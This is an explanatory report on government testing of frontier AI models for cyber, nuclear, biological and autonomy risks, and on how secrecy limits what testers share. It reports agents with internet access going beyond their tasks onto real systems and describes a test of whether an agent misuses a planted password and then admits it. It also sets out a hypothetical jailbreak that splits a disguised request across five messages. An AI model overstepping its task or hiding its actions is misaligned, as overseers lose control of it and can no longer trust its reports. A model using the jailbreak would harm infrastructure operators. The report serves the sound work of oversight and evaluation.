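# How governments test AI for cyber, biological and autonomy risks, and how secrecy limits what they share with developers

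## What governments test for and what they keep secret

Since 2023 the governments of the United Kingdom and the United States have tested frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for abilities that could threaten national security. They test whether a model can help someone attack computer systems or make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and whether it takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, do much of this work. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind voluntarily submit their models for testing, often before releasing them to the public.

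Some tests rely on knowledge that governments keep secret or that would be dangerous to publish. Testers may therefore tell a developer only part of what they learned about its model, and they usually tell the public less.

### What the tests look for

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Some evaluations measure capability, meaning what the model can do when nothing restrains it. Others measure safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring a developer uses to stop its model from giving harmful help. A model that refuses every dangerous question does well on safeguards, but its refusals leave its capability unknown. So developers frequently give American testers versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology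 (NIST), CAISI's parent agency.

In a simple cyber test, evaluators build a small imitation of a company's network on isolated machines, leave a software flaw in one of them and put a marked file on another. They give the model a command line and tell it to fetch the file. A model that exploits the flaw but cannot reach the next machine gets partial credit.

For biology, testers often measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with other sources such as the internet. Two groups of volunteers might each plan how to grow a harmless virus that stands in for a dangerous one, one group with only a search engine and the other with the model as well. Virologists then mark the plans without knowing who wrote which. Testers have fewer such substitutes for nuclear weapons. In April 2024, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the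 part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began probing Anthropic's Claude for dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

Tests of autonomous action examine what a model might do without a malicious user. Evaluators might tell an AI agent, a model that can use software tools and work through a task by itself, to repair a broken program. They leave an administrator's password in a nearby file, with a note that only staff may use it. The agent could finish sooner with the password, so the evaluators watch whether it uses it and, if so, whether it admits this afterwards. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) classes this area under "loss of control", together with a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

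### Why a state may know things a developer cannot

Ministers also argued in that founding paper that only governments could run national security tests, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The detailed design of nuclear weapons is the clearest case. Signals intelligence agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) also know of software flaws that the vendors have not found. Officials in both countries decide case by case whether to warn the vendor or keep the flaw for intelligence work. Intelligence services may also know what a particular group has tried and where it got stuck, which helps testers identify the kind of help from a model that would matter.

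A developer can hire a retired weapons designer, but the designer is still bound to secrecy. Secrecy makes even grading a model's answers difficult. If a company asks its model how a warhead component works and gets a fluent reply, nobody at the company can tell whether it is right. A government expert can, but telling the company that the reply is correct would confirm a secret to people who aren't authorized to know it.

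The ministers' claim is strongest for nuclear weapons. It is weaker for biology, because most of the relevant science is in open journals and university laboratories, and for cyber, because private security firms find many of the flaws. It hardly holds for autonomous action, because developers watch their own agents work every day.

### How the testing began, and who does it

On 2 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met AI executives and agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome, including the launch of AISI. On 29 August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI formally agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release, as described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.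 Two months later, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that called for classified testing as well. The text is available from the American Presidency Project, an online archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

Biden divided the testing by secrecy as well as by subject. The Commerce Department's institute handled unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks and autonomous behaviour, and had 180 days to try out at least two frontier models before their release. Classified tests went to agencies that already held the relevant secrets. NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of a model's use in cyberattacks. The Energy Department, mainly through NNSA, also had 120 days to seek the ability to test models for nuclear risks. It then had to finish its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it, including tests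 of versions that its own specialists had modified to perform better.

For biology and chemistry, he asked only for a roadmap within 210 days and a pilot project. The roadmap had to cover how to keep outsiders from mistaking a classified test for work on biological or chemical weapons, which treaties ban. He assigned no classified tests of autonomous action. The whole scheme depended on developers agreeing to take part.

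President Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The public text mainly concerns AI that the military and intelligence services use, and it does not repeat Biden's division of the tests. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may go further. Testing nevertheless continued under CAISI's agreements with developers, and the May 2026 agreements allow for work in classified environments.

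| Institution | Parent body | Founding date | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (AI Safety Institute until February 2025) | Cabinet Office | November 2023 | None; developers give access voluntarily |
| CAISI (US AI Safety Institute until June 2025; officially CAISSI since autumn 2026) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | November 2023 | None; voluntary agreements |
| TRAINS Taskforce | CAISI convenes and chairs it | November 2024 | None of its own |
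| NNSA and the national laboratories | Department of Energy | NNSA 2000; Los Alamos, the oldest weapons laboratory, 1943 | The department controls access to nuclear weapons data; no express power to demand a model |
| NSA | Department of Defense | November 1952 | Decides which models a 2026 executive order on cyber testing covers; developers take part voluntarily |

According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members of the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce included NSA, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and ten Energy Department laboratories, and more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. The UK's AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, when the prime minister broke up its former department, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

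AISI is not a regulator and does not decide whether models are released. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of any statutory power to obtain models among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. Testers who rely on a developer's goodwill for access have a practical reason to respect its wishes about what they publish.

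### The kinds of secrecy

Classification imposes the strictest general secrecy rules. An executive order that President Obama signed in 2009 lets the president and authorised officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, if its release could damage national security. Only people with a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know may then read it. If the test questions come from an intelligence report, an engineer without a clearance may see neither the questions nor the model's answers. Clearing a few of the developer's employees only partly solves this problem, because they may not share the information with the uncleared colleagues who would have to retrain the model. Britain has a similar system, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 backs it with criminal penalties.

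The United States has a separate law for nuclear weapons information, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. This information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, even if no official has marked it as secret. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret". On a literal reading, a chatbot that worked out part of a bomb design in a private data centre would have produced Restricted Data, and an employee who forwarded the transcript might be breaking the law.

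It is unclear whether courts would go that far. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author had worked without access to classified files. It won a preliminary injunction, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on the doctrine. The Biden administration still saw a practical problem. Its October 2024 memorandum required the Energy Department, in its yearly assessments, to recommend any action needed to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data.

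Controlled unclassified information is a less restrictive American category than classified information. Agencies apply it where a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protection, such as to details of weak points in a power grid or confidential business data they hold. Officials may share it with someone who has no clearance but needs it for a lawful government purpose, which could include a developer repairing its model. They may not simply publish it.

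Much dangerous knowledge carries no government secrecy marking. Dual-use information has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a laboratory method that speeds up vaccine research may also help somebody make a virus spread more easily. Scientists, journals, funders and test designers decide for themselves what to leave out, mostly following custom and grant conditions. A tester can usually discuss such details with a developer in private and still keep them out of a public report.

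Designers of held-out tests keep the questions private so that models can't learn them in training. The developer in particular must not see the questions, even if they are all harmless. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, gave a similar reason for keeping its methods confidential, saying that anyone who knew them could manipulate the results.

Government testers must also keep developers' secrets. Developers' nondisclosure terms can bar testers from describing a model's safeguards or mentioning that an unreleased model exists. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without authorization, trade secrets they learn at work. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models still unreleased. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the early US agreements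 did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

One result can fall under several of these rules. For example, if NSA declassifies a question that testers asked an unreleased model, the developer's contract may still stop the testers from publishing the model's answer.

### Where the information goes

Developers share models, technical documents and their own test results with governments. This sharing depends on the developers' consent and on their confidence that officials will protect what they receive. In October 2026 a British minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes the agreements behind that access as voluntary.

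Governments report their findings to developers. Biden made the Commerce Department's institute the main channel for warnings that a model could seriously harm public safety, and experts from other agencies now give feedback through TRAINS. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how the institute's specialists look for weaknesses together with the companies. Classification does the most damage when governments share findings, because the people who can fix the model usually lack security clearances.

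Governments share less with the public. The AI Security Institute publishes research and selected results, but acknowledges that it can't publish its full methods because its work is sensitive. Developers can also withhold results. Anthropic announced the NNSA tests of Claude in November 2024 but disclosed no findings, citing their sensitivity.

The Bletchley participants planned to share results with other countries where a model would be in use, provided they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", a condition that gives governments wide discretion. Some American classified documents carry a marking that bars sharing them with any foreign national, including those of close allies. The United States can share Restricted Data with another country only under a formal agreement, such as the one on nuclear weapons it signed with Britain in 1958. A developer's contract with one government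 does not automatically let that government share what it learns with another.

### How much detail a finding can carry

In a hypothetical case, a model refuses to help attack a water company's pumps. An American testing team then disguises the request as a maintenance log, spreads it over five messages, and gets a working attack. The attack exploits a flaw in the pump controller that is known to the NSA but not to the manufacturer.

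If the team shares the full method, including every message and reply, the developer's engineers can replay the attack, see why the filters missed it, retrain the model and replay the attack to check the fix. But the engineers also learn about a classified flaw, and the team can never again use those five messages as a fair test.

Testers can reveal less by describing the weakness, for example by saying that the filters miss harmful requests that look like maintenance records and arrive in pieces. Competent engineers can use that description to write their own examples and fix the problems they find, but they cannot be sure they have fixed the same weakness until the testers try the new version.

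The team might pass on only a score, say 14 successful attacks in 20 attempts, compared with 3 in 20 for the previous model. A developer could reasonably delay a release on that evidence, but its engineers would not know where to start looking for the cause. Even a score can be sensitive, because an attacker could use it to choose a model.

At the lowest level of disclosure, the team tells the developer only "we have a concern" about industrial systems. The developer can hold the model back, release it without a fix, or block the whole subject, which would also shut out the engineers who run waterworks. If the testers have made a mistake, no outsider can find it.

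In this case the team has a better option, because the disguise and the pump flaw are separate. It could swap the secret flaw for a published one, check that the disguise still works, and give the developer everything. The team can't make such a swap when the danger lies in what the model knows. If a model correctly explains how part of a nuclear weapon works, the developer would need to see that explanation to block it, but the explanation is secret.

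## Nuclear weapons: testing Claude in a Top Secret cloud

NNSA and Anthropic spent more than a year working around this obstacle. In April 2024, NNSA specialists began questioning Claude in a Top Secret computing environment, where they could draw on what they knew about weapons. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the work had produced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign ones. The classifier looks for signs that a user is trying to develop a weapon, so its builders did not need to know the correct answers to that user's questions.

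### Taking the model to the experts

NNSA specialists can't type a question from a weapons file into the public version of Claude, because the question may contain Restricted Data and would pass through company servers that uncleared engineers maintain. So Anthropic had to put a copy of the model where the specialists could use it. It used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic told Axios that it believed nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before.

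In a pilot that ran until February 2025, the specialists red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, meaning they attacked the models as a hostile user would to find their weaknesses. Weapons specialists have a large advantage over a company's own red team because they can tell which answers are correct.

This arrangement allowed the testing, but made it harder for Anthropic to fix any problems it found, because the people who could change Claude could not freely read the classified transcripts.

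### From secret knowledge to a usable tool

After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing nuclear weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Neither side has published the list. A hypothetical example is a user who moves from asking how enrichment works to asking how to hide a purchase from export inspectors.

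Anthropic said the list was written "at a classification level such that it could be shared with our team", but did not name the level. Controlled unclassified information would fit that description.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff then built the classifier from the list. They needed conversations to test it on, but NNSA could not share its classified sessions with Claude, and Anthropic could not share its customers' private chats. The two organizations used invented prompts instead. NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, each with an expected label of harmful or benign. The full set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

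Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked the scores against the expected labels. Anthropic made changes in response to their comments, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

By the end, Anthropic knew what kinds of conversation worried the weapons specialists, had seen some examples, and knew how closely its labels matched theirs. Anthropic has said only that NNSA needed to keep "certain information" classified. That information probably included the reasons for some of the indicators and the specialists' judgement of which answers from Claude were correct. Engineers who don't know the reason for an indicator will struggle to recognise a new variant of it, so they still depend on NNSA for updates.

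The public knows even less, because Anthropic has never disclosed whether the specialists got anything dangerous out of Claude 3 Sonnet or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifier's results don't help with that question, because they measure how well a program sorts conversations, which it could do accurately even if the model knew no weapons secrets.

### What a test of 300 prompts can establish

In the test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* was corrected to say that the classifier had mislabelled 5.2% of the harmful conversations as benign, rather than benign ones as harmful.

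Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were benign, but its percentages allow an estimate. The classifier's only errors were harmful prompts it missed. These were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all the prompts, so about 73% of the set was harmful. Assuming that the figures come from a set of 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and about 80 were benign, and the classifier missed about 11.

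Flagging none of 80 benign prompts is weak evidence that the classifier never raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags a proportion *p* of all benign conversations of this kind, the chance that it flags none of *n* such prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a value of *p* as plausible if this chance is at least 5%. The largest such value is roughly 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three. With 80 prompts the limit is about 3.7%, so a classifier that wrongly flags one benign conversation in 27 could still have flagged none of the 80.

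The miss rate is uncertain too. With about 11 misses in 220 prompts, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 3% to 9%.

The test was too small to support Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning", and it may also have been too easy. Anthropic acknowledged that the invented prompts were clear examples and that real traffic turned out to be "more complex and surprising". It did not say how many of the harmful prompts imitated a user trying to disguise the request, or whether the published figures came from new prompts or from ones the two sides had already used to improve the classifier. If the prompts were reused, the figures would overstate its accuracy.

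### Why most alarms are probably false

Even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble when misuse is rare. In a hypothetical example, the classifier screens 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects, and 10 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. At the detection rate from the test, it would catch 9.5 of those attempts on average.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms | Real attempts caught | Share of alarms that are real |
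|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (the most the test allows) | about 3,700 | 9.5 | about 1 in 390 |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 9.5 | about 1 in 110 |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 9.5 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 9.5 | about 1 in 2 |

On these assumptions, at least half the alarms are real only if the classifier wrongly flags at most about one in 10,000 benign conversations. By the rule of three, Anthropic would have to run about 30,000 benign prompts without a false alarm to show that the classifier had reached this rate. If only one of the 100,000 conversations were a real attempt, even the classifier in the bottom row would raise about ten false alarms for each real alarm.

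The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic used it on live traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these errors with a second tool, which it calls hierarchical summarization. The tool reviews flagged conversations together, and the wider context showed that people were discussing current events.

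A second check of this sort can greatly increase the share of flagged conversations that are real attempts. In the row with 1,000 false alarms, if the second check clears 99% of them and keeps every real attempt, human reviewers get about 20 conversations, of which nine or ten are real. An alarm that is nearly always wrong would be a poor reason to close somebody's account, but it can still be useful as a reason to look again.

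In August 2025 the classifier was an experimental addition to Anthropic's safeguards, and the company ran it on only some of Claude's traffic. Anthropic reported that it had caught concerning material there, but the only example given involved the company's own red-teamers. Unaware that the classifier was running, they sent Claude deliberately alarming prompts, and it flagged them. That is a fair blind test of whether the system is working, but it doesn't show whether the classifier has ever caught someone who wanted a weapon.

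### Whether a chatbot adds to the nuclear danger

One objection to the project is that the basic physics of the bomb is 80 years old. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked young physicists without access to weapons secrets to design a bomb from published work. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. All nine nuclear-armed states built their first weapons without help from AI, and another state that wants such weapons can hire physicists.

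A would-be bomb maker also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which no chatbot can supply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reached a similar view after a series of workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. Its *Research Update* (2026) calls access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge, "the principal bottleneck". It suggests that strengthening the physical and cyber security of nuclear sites may be a better use of effort than concentrating on AI models.

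These arguments are good reasons not to expect much from the classifier, but weaker reasons not to test. The Livermore physicists had doctorates and three years, and a small group with stolen material might have neither. The experiment also produced only a design on paper, and governments still classify the details needed to turn such a design into a working weapon. NNSA would want to know if a model could reliably supply those details, and only people inside the weapons establishment could find out.

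A model might also help someone obtain nuclear material. The workshop experts worried that AI could piece together scattered public information about a nuclear site, work out its layout, refine a plan of attack or write messages to deceive its staff. Much of this information is harmless by itself, and similar information could be about a dam or a refinery. A classifier trained to recognise weapons development might not flag a user who asks only about shift patterns and perimeter fences.

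Another objection is that outsiders can't check any of this. NNSA wrote the indicators and confirmed the labels, and Anthropic reported the score. Both had reasons to want a success. Anthropic is also a supplier to the nuclear weapons complex. In July 2025, a month before the announcement, it offered Claude to about 10,000 staff at one weapons laboratory, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. These interests make an independent check more valuable, though they don't mean that anyone skewed the results.

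Keeping the list of indicators secret serves a purpose, since anyone who had it could word their questions to avoid detection. Anthropic could still publish the number of benign prompts, the share of live alarms that turned out to be false and the proportion of traffic it screens without revealing any indicators. Specialists from a laboratory that had no part in the project could also test the classifier on their own prompts and publish the score.

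### The security risks of working with the laboratories

Some people worry more that a developer working with weapons laboratories might acquire sensitive data, or lose it to a foreign intelligence service. The classifier project gives little support to the first worry, because NNSA chose what to put on the list and the classified material stayed in a classified environment.

The laboratories' scientific partnerships with AI companies involve much more data. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes the companies' interest to the laboratories' decades of archived scientific data and to their supercomputers, which can simulate nuclear reactions and ageing materials in detail that nobody else can match. Developers are running short of high-quality training data. Congress has set aside $150 million for the laboratories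 to build AI models for science with industry.

The weapons systems run on networks with no internet connection, but AI projects often use less restricted systems around them, such as shared research clusters and cloud tools. CSIS warns that a spy who broke into one of these to steal a company's model could also get information about nuclear work. A spy could also avoid the laboratories and steal from a partner with weaker security. Hackers linked to China have already used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data from important targets.

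Intrusions also risk escalation. American officials who find an intruder in a network close to nuclear research may be unable to tell whether the intruder wants commercial secrets or is scouting the weapons systems, so they might respond much more forcefully than they would to ordinary theft. CSIS notes that this risk could make some foreign governments more cautious about stealing, but would make any attack more dangerous.

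The partnerships also have benefits. AI can help the laboratories find faults in the weapons stockpile through simulation and detect intrusions into their networks, and Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's models on one of its supercomputers. CSIS recommends keeping the partnerships but tightening their security. It proposes, among other measures, verifying the identity of everyone who uses the shared data and keeping the most sensitive information inside the laboratories. NNSA had done something similar to that last measure when it gave Anthropic the indicators but withheld the secret information they were based on.

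### Whether other developers followed

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and presented the project as a blueprint for other companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. There is no public sign that any of them has, though one could be using the method without saying so. The Forum's January 2026 update mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's announcement, but reports no adoption.

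The Forum's experts pointed out at the start that it is hard to make progress on weapons development without access to highly classified information, so the Forum studied the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian facilities instead. It now wants to design nuclear evaluations that need no secret information. Companies could share these much more easily, but a developer could not use them to find out whether its model can provide information that only a weapons designer would recognise.

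Copying the classifier may also be harder than Anthropic's spokesperson suggested. The software is ordinary, but the list came from a year of work by government specialists on one company's models. Another developer would presumably need NNSA's permission to see the list and the agency's help to check the results.

### What the 2026 dispute did to the work

That dependence on the government became a problem for Anthropic in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk.

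The president ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. The order covered NNSA, which had no part in the dispute. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, suspended the government-wide ban, finding that the government's actions appeared "designed to punish Anthropic", according to FedScoop. She ruled for the company again on 27 August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate Pentagon designation by two votes to one, and the Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports. On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case.

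Relations with the civilian agencies have recovered further. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* describes an agreement of 27 October that gives federal agencies a 40% discount on Claude. The agreement includes environments for sensitive but unclassified work, but NNSA's tests need a classified environment and specialists with time to spend on them.

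There is no firm public account of whether NNSA stopped testing Claude or, if it did, whether it has resumed, and neither the court rulings nor the discount settles this. The classifier runs on Anthropic's systems, so an order to federal agencies could not switch it off. But Anthropic has released much more capable models since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without NNSA, it can keep screening for the signs that worried the specialists in 2025, though it cannot find out whether a newer model gives them reason to add new ones.

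## Cyberattacks: how the UK built its testing institute

NNSA already employed nuclear weapons specialists when it began testing Claude, but the British government had to build its testing team almost from nothing. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the technology investor Ian Hogarth recalls that the science department employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023 to lead the team that became AISI. Within a year he had more than 30 technical staff, and by June 2026 AISI had more than 100.

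### Building a team inside government

AISI's senior staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies it tests. Other recruits came from universities and British intelligence agencies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in The Indian Express in May 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI pays less than the private sector. It competes for staff by offering access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and influence over policy. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

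The AI Security Institute (AISI) began with £100 million of public money. By June 2026 it reported funding of £66 million per financial year. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. CAISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. AISI also has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with academic researchers.

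AISI's engineers wrote their own testing software, Inspect. A tester using Inspect writes a task, gives the model tools such as a command line, sets the marking rules, and can run the same task on many models. AISI released Inspect publicly for free in May 2024, and businesses and other governments began using it. Publishing it revealed no secrets, because the tasks are separate files that AISI can keep private.

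The intelligence agencies were involved from early on. By May 2024 AISI's advisory board included a deputy national security adviser and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. According to the UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025), AISI also works closely with defence science agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps protect British networks.

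### Testing on the companies' computers

In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let his government test new models before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the negotiations that followed. Officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy of it. The companies refused, partly because other governments would then ask for the same. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface.

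AISI therefore tested the models on the developers' servers, where company staff could have watched. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and AISI's staff would not type classified information into the models. The testers looked for harmless substitutes instead. For a cyber test, that could be an invented company whose computers have ordinary software flaws.

NNSA, by contrast, had brought the model into a Top Secret cloud. Under AISI's arrangement, testers cannot ask the model directly about state secrets, but their findings are easier to share because an engineer without a clearance can read the transcripts. AISI could still use intelligence about where attackers get stuck to choose its tasks, without putting any of it in the prompts.

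### From single tasks to whole networks

AISI's simpler cyber tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent has to find a piece of text, the flag, on a target computer. Each tests one or a few skills, such as spotting a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption.

AISI grades these tasks by the experience and time a human would need. Models completed fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025, according to a summary of AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the technology news site DIGIT. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, which can require ten years of experience.

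Testers can compare models by the length of the tasks they complete. They estimate how long an expert needs for each task, then find the longest tasks that a model completes at a chosen success rate. In December 2025 AISI reported that this length was doubling about every eight months for some cyber tasks. At that pace, the best models would go from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks in 16 months. AISI's measurements in May 2026 pointed to faster growth.

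A single task, even a difficult one, leaves out much of what an attacker does. Someone breaking into a company usually has to get onto one machine, steal a password, move to other machines, gain administrator access and find the valuable data. AISI tests whether a model can do all of this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires an attack of 32 steps.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later. Mythos completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. In May AISI reported results for a later version of Mythos, saved after further training, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

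| Model | Results reported | Completed attempts | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | about 11–60% |
| Later Mythos checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | about 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | about 11–60% |

A small gain in reliability makes a large difference over 32 steps. If every step were equally hard and the model had one try at each, a model with success rate *s* per step would finish with probability *s*³². A model with a 96.3% success rate per step would finish three times in ten, and one with a 98.4% rate would finish six times in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry one, so these figures are only illustrative.

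### What ten attempts can establish

The intervals in the table, calculated with the Wilson method, give the true completion rates reasonably consistent with each result. They are wide because ten attempts is a small sample. The intervals for the two versions of Mythos overlap between 31% and 60%, so the later version may be no better at this test.

Two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is real, so the results need a direct comparison. Fisher's exact test shows that if the two versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. AISI would need to run each version about 42 times to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

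The exact success rate may not matter much to a security official. One completed attack proves that the model can do it, and an attacker can try again. With a 30% success rate, three independent attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success. Even with an 11% rate, ten attempts give a 69% chance.

Failures are harder to interpret, because an agent uses computing power with every command it tries and testers have to stop it at some point. In July 2026 AISI warned that lower-budget tests can understate a model's cyber abilities (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A model that failed seven times might have finished some of those attacks with a larger budget. The intervals in the table don't account for this, because they measure only chance variation in a small number of attempts.

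### How a simulation differs from a defended network

The designers of a cyber range know that at least one route through it works, because they put it there. Ranges also tend to be small and tidy, and often nobody defends them. A real company may have thousands of machines, security staff who read alerts, and software that cuts off any computer behaving strangely.

Defenders also reduce how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing an attack, and each failure carries a 50% chance that the defenders notice and lock the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of eventually succeeding is 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%. On an undefended range, it would approach 100% as the attempts continued.

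A range can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. In a real attack, a human could help the model when it gets stuck, supply a password stolen elsewhere, or pick the worst-protected of a hundred companies. Many small organisations have nobody watching their networks at night.

Connecting agents to the internet could make AISI's tests more realistic, but it is risky. In July 2026, some agents with internet access went beyond their tasks and acted on real systems, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters for those tests to measure the models' full abilities, so an ordinary customer would not have had the same help from the models.

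Attackers already use AI against real networks. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI tools had helped whoever attacked the Department for Work and Pensions that month. He also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. His account doesn't show how much of the work the AI did. A person may have used a model for only parts of the attack, which is different from a model completing 32 steps alone.

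### What AISI publishes and what it withholds

AISI publishes much more about its tests than NNSA and Anthropic have about theirs, but it restricts details that would help someone carry out an attack or prepare a model for the tests.

| Information | Who usually gets it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selected scores and trends | Everyone | To inform policy and public debate |
| Inspect and general methods | Everyone | To help others build and run tests |
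| The full test method | AISI staff who need it | A developer could prepare its model for the tests |
| Ways around a model's safeguards | The developer; security agencies where relevant | The developer can fix them, but attackers could use them |
| Names of models under test | The developer and the officials involved | Commercial confidentiality |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also restricts information internally. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that AISI divides staff into groups with named members, and each group sees only what its work requires. AISI gives a code name to every major developer and every test of an unreleased model.

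AISI also says there that it wants to tell developers enough for them to trust a result and fix the problem, without revealing its full method. It was still working out how to do this when a finding might affect national security. Keeping classified material out of the prompts had not fully resolved this difficulty, because a model could find a serious flaw in widely used software during an unclassified test, and officials might then want to keep the flaw secret.

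Ministers are equally guarded about current tests. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

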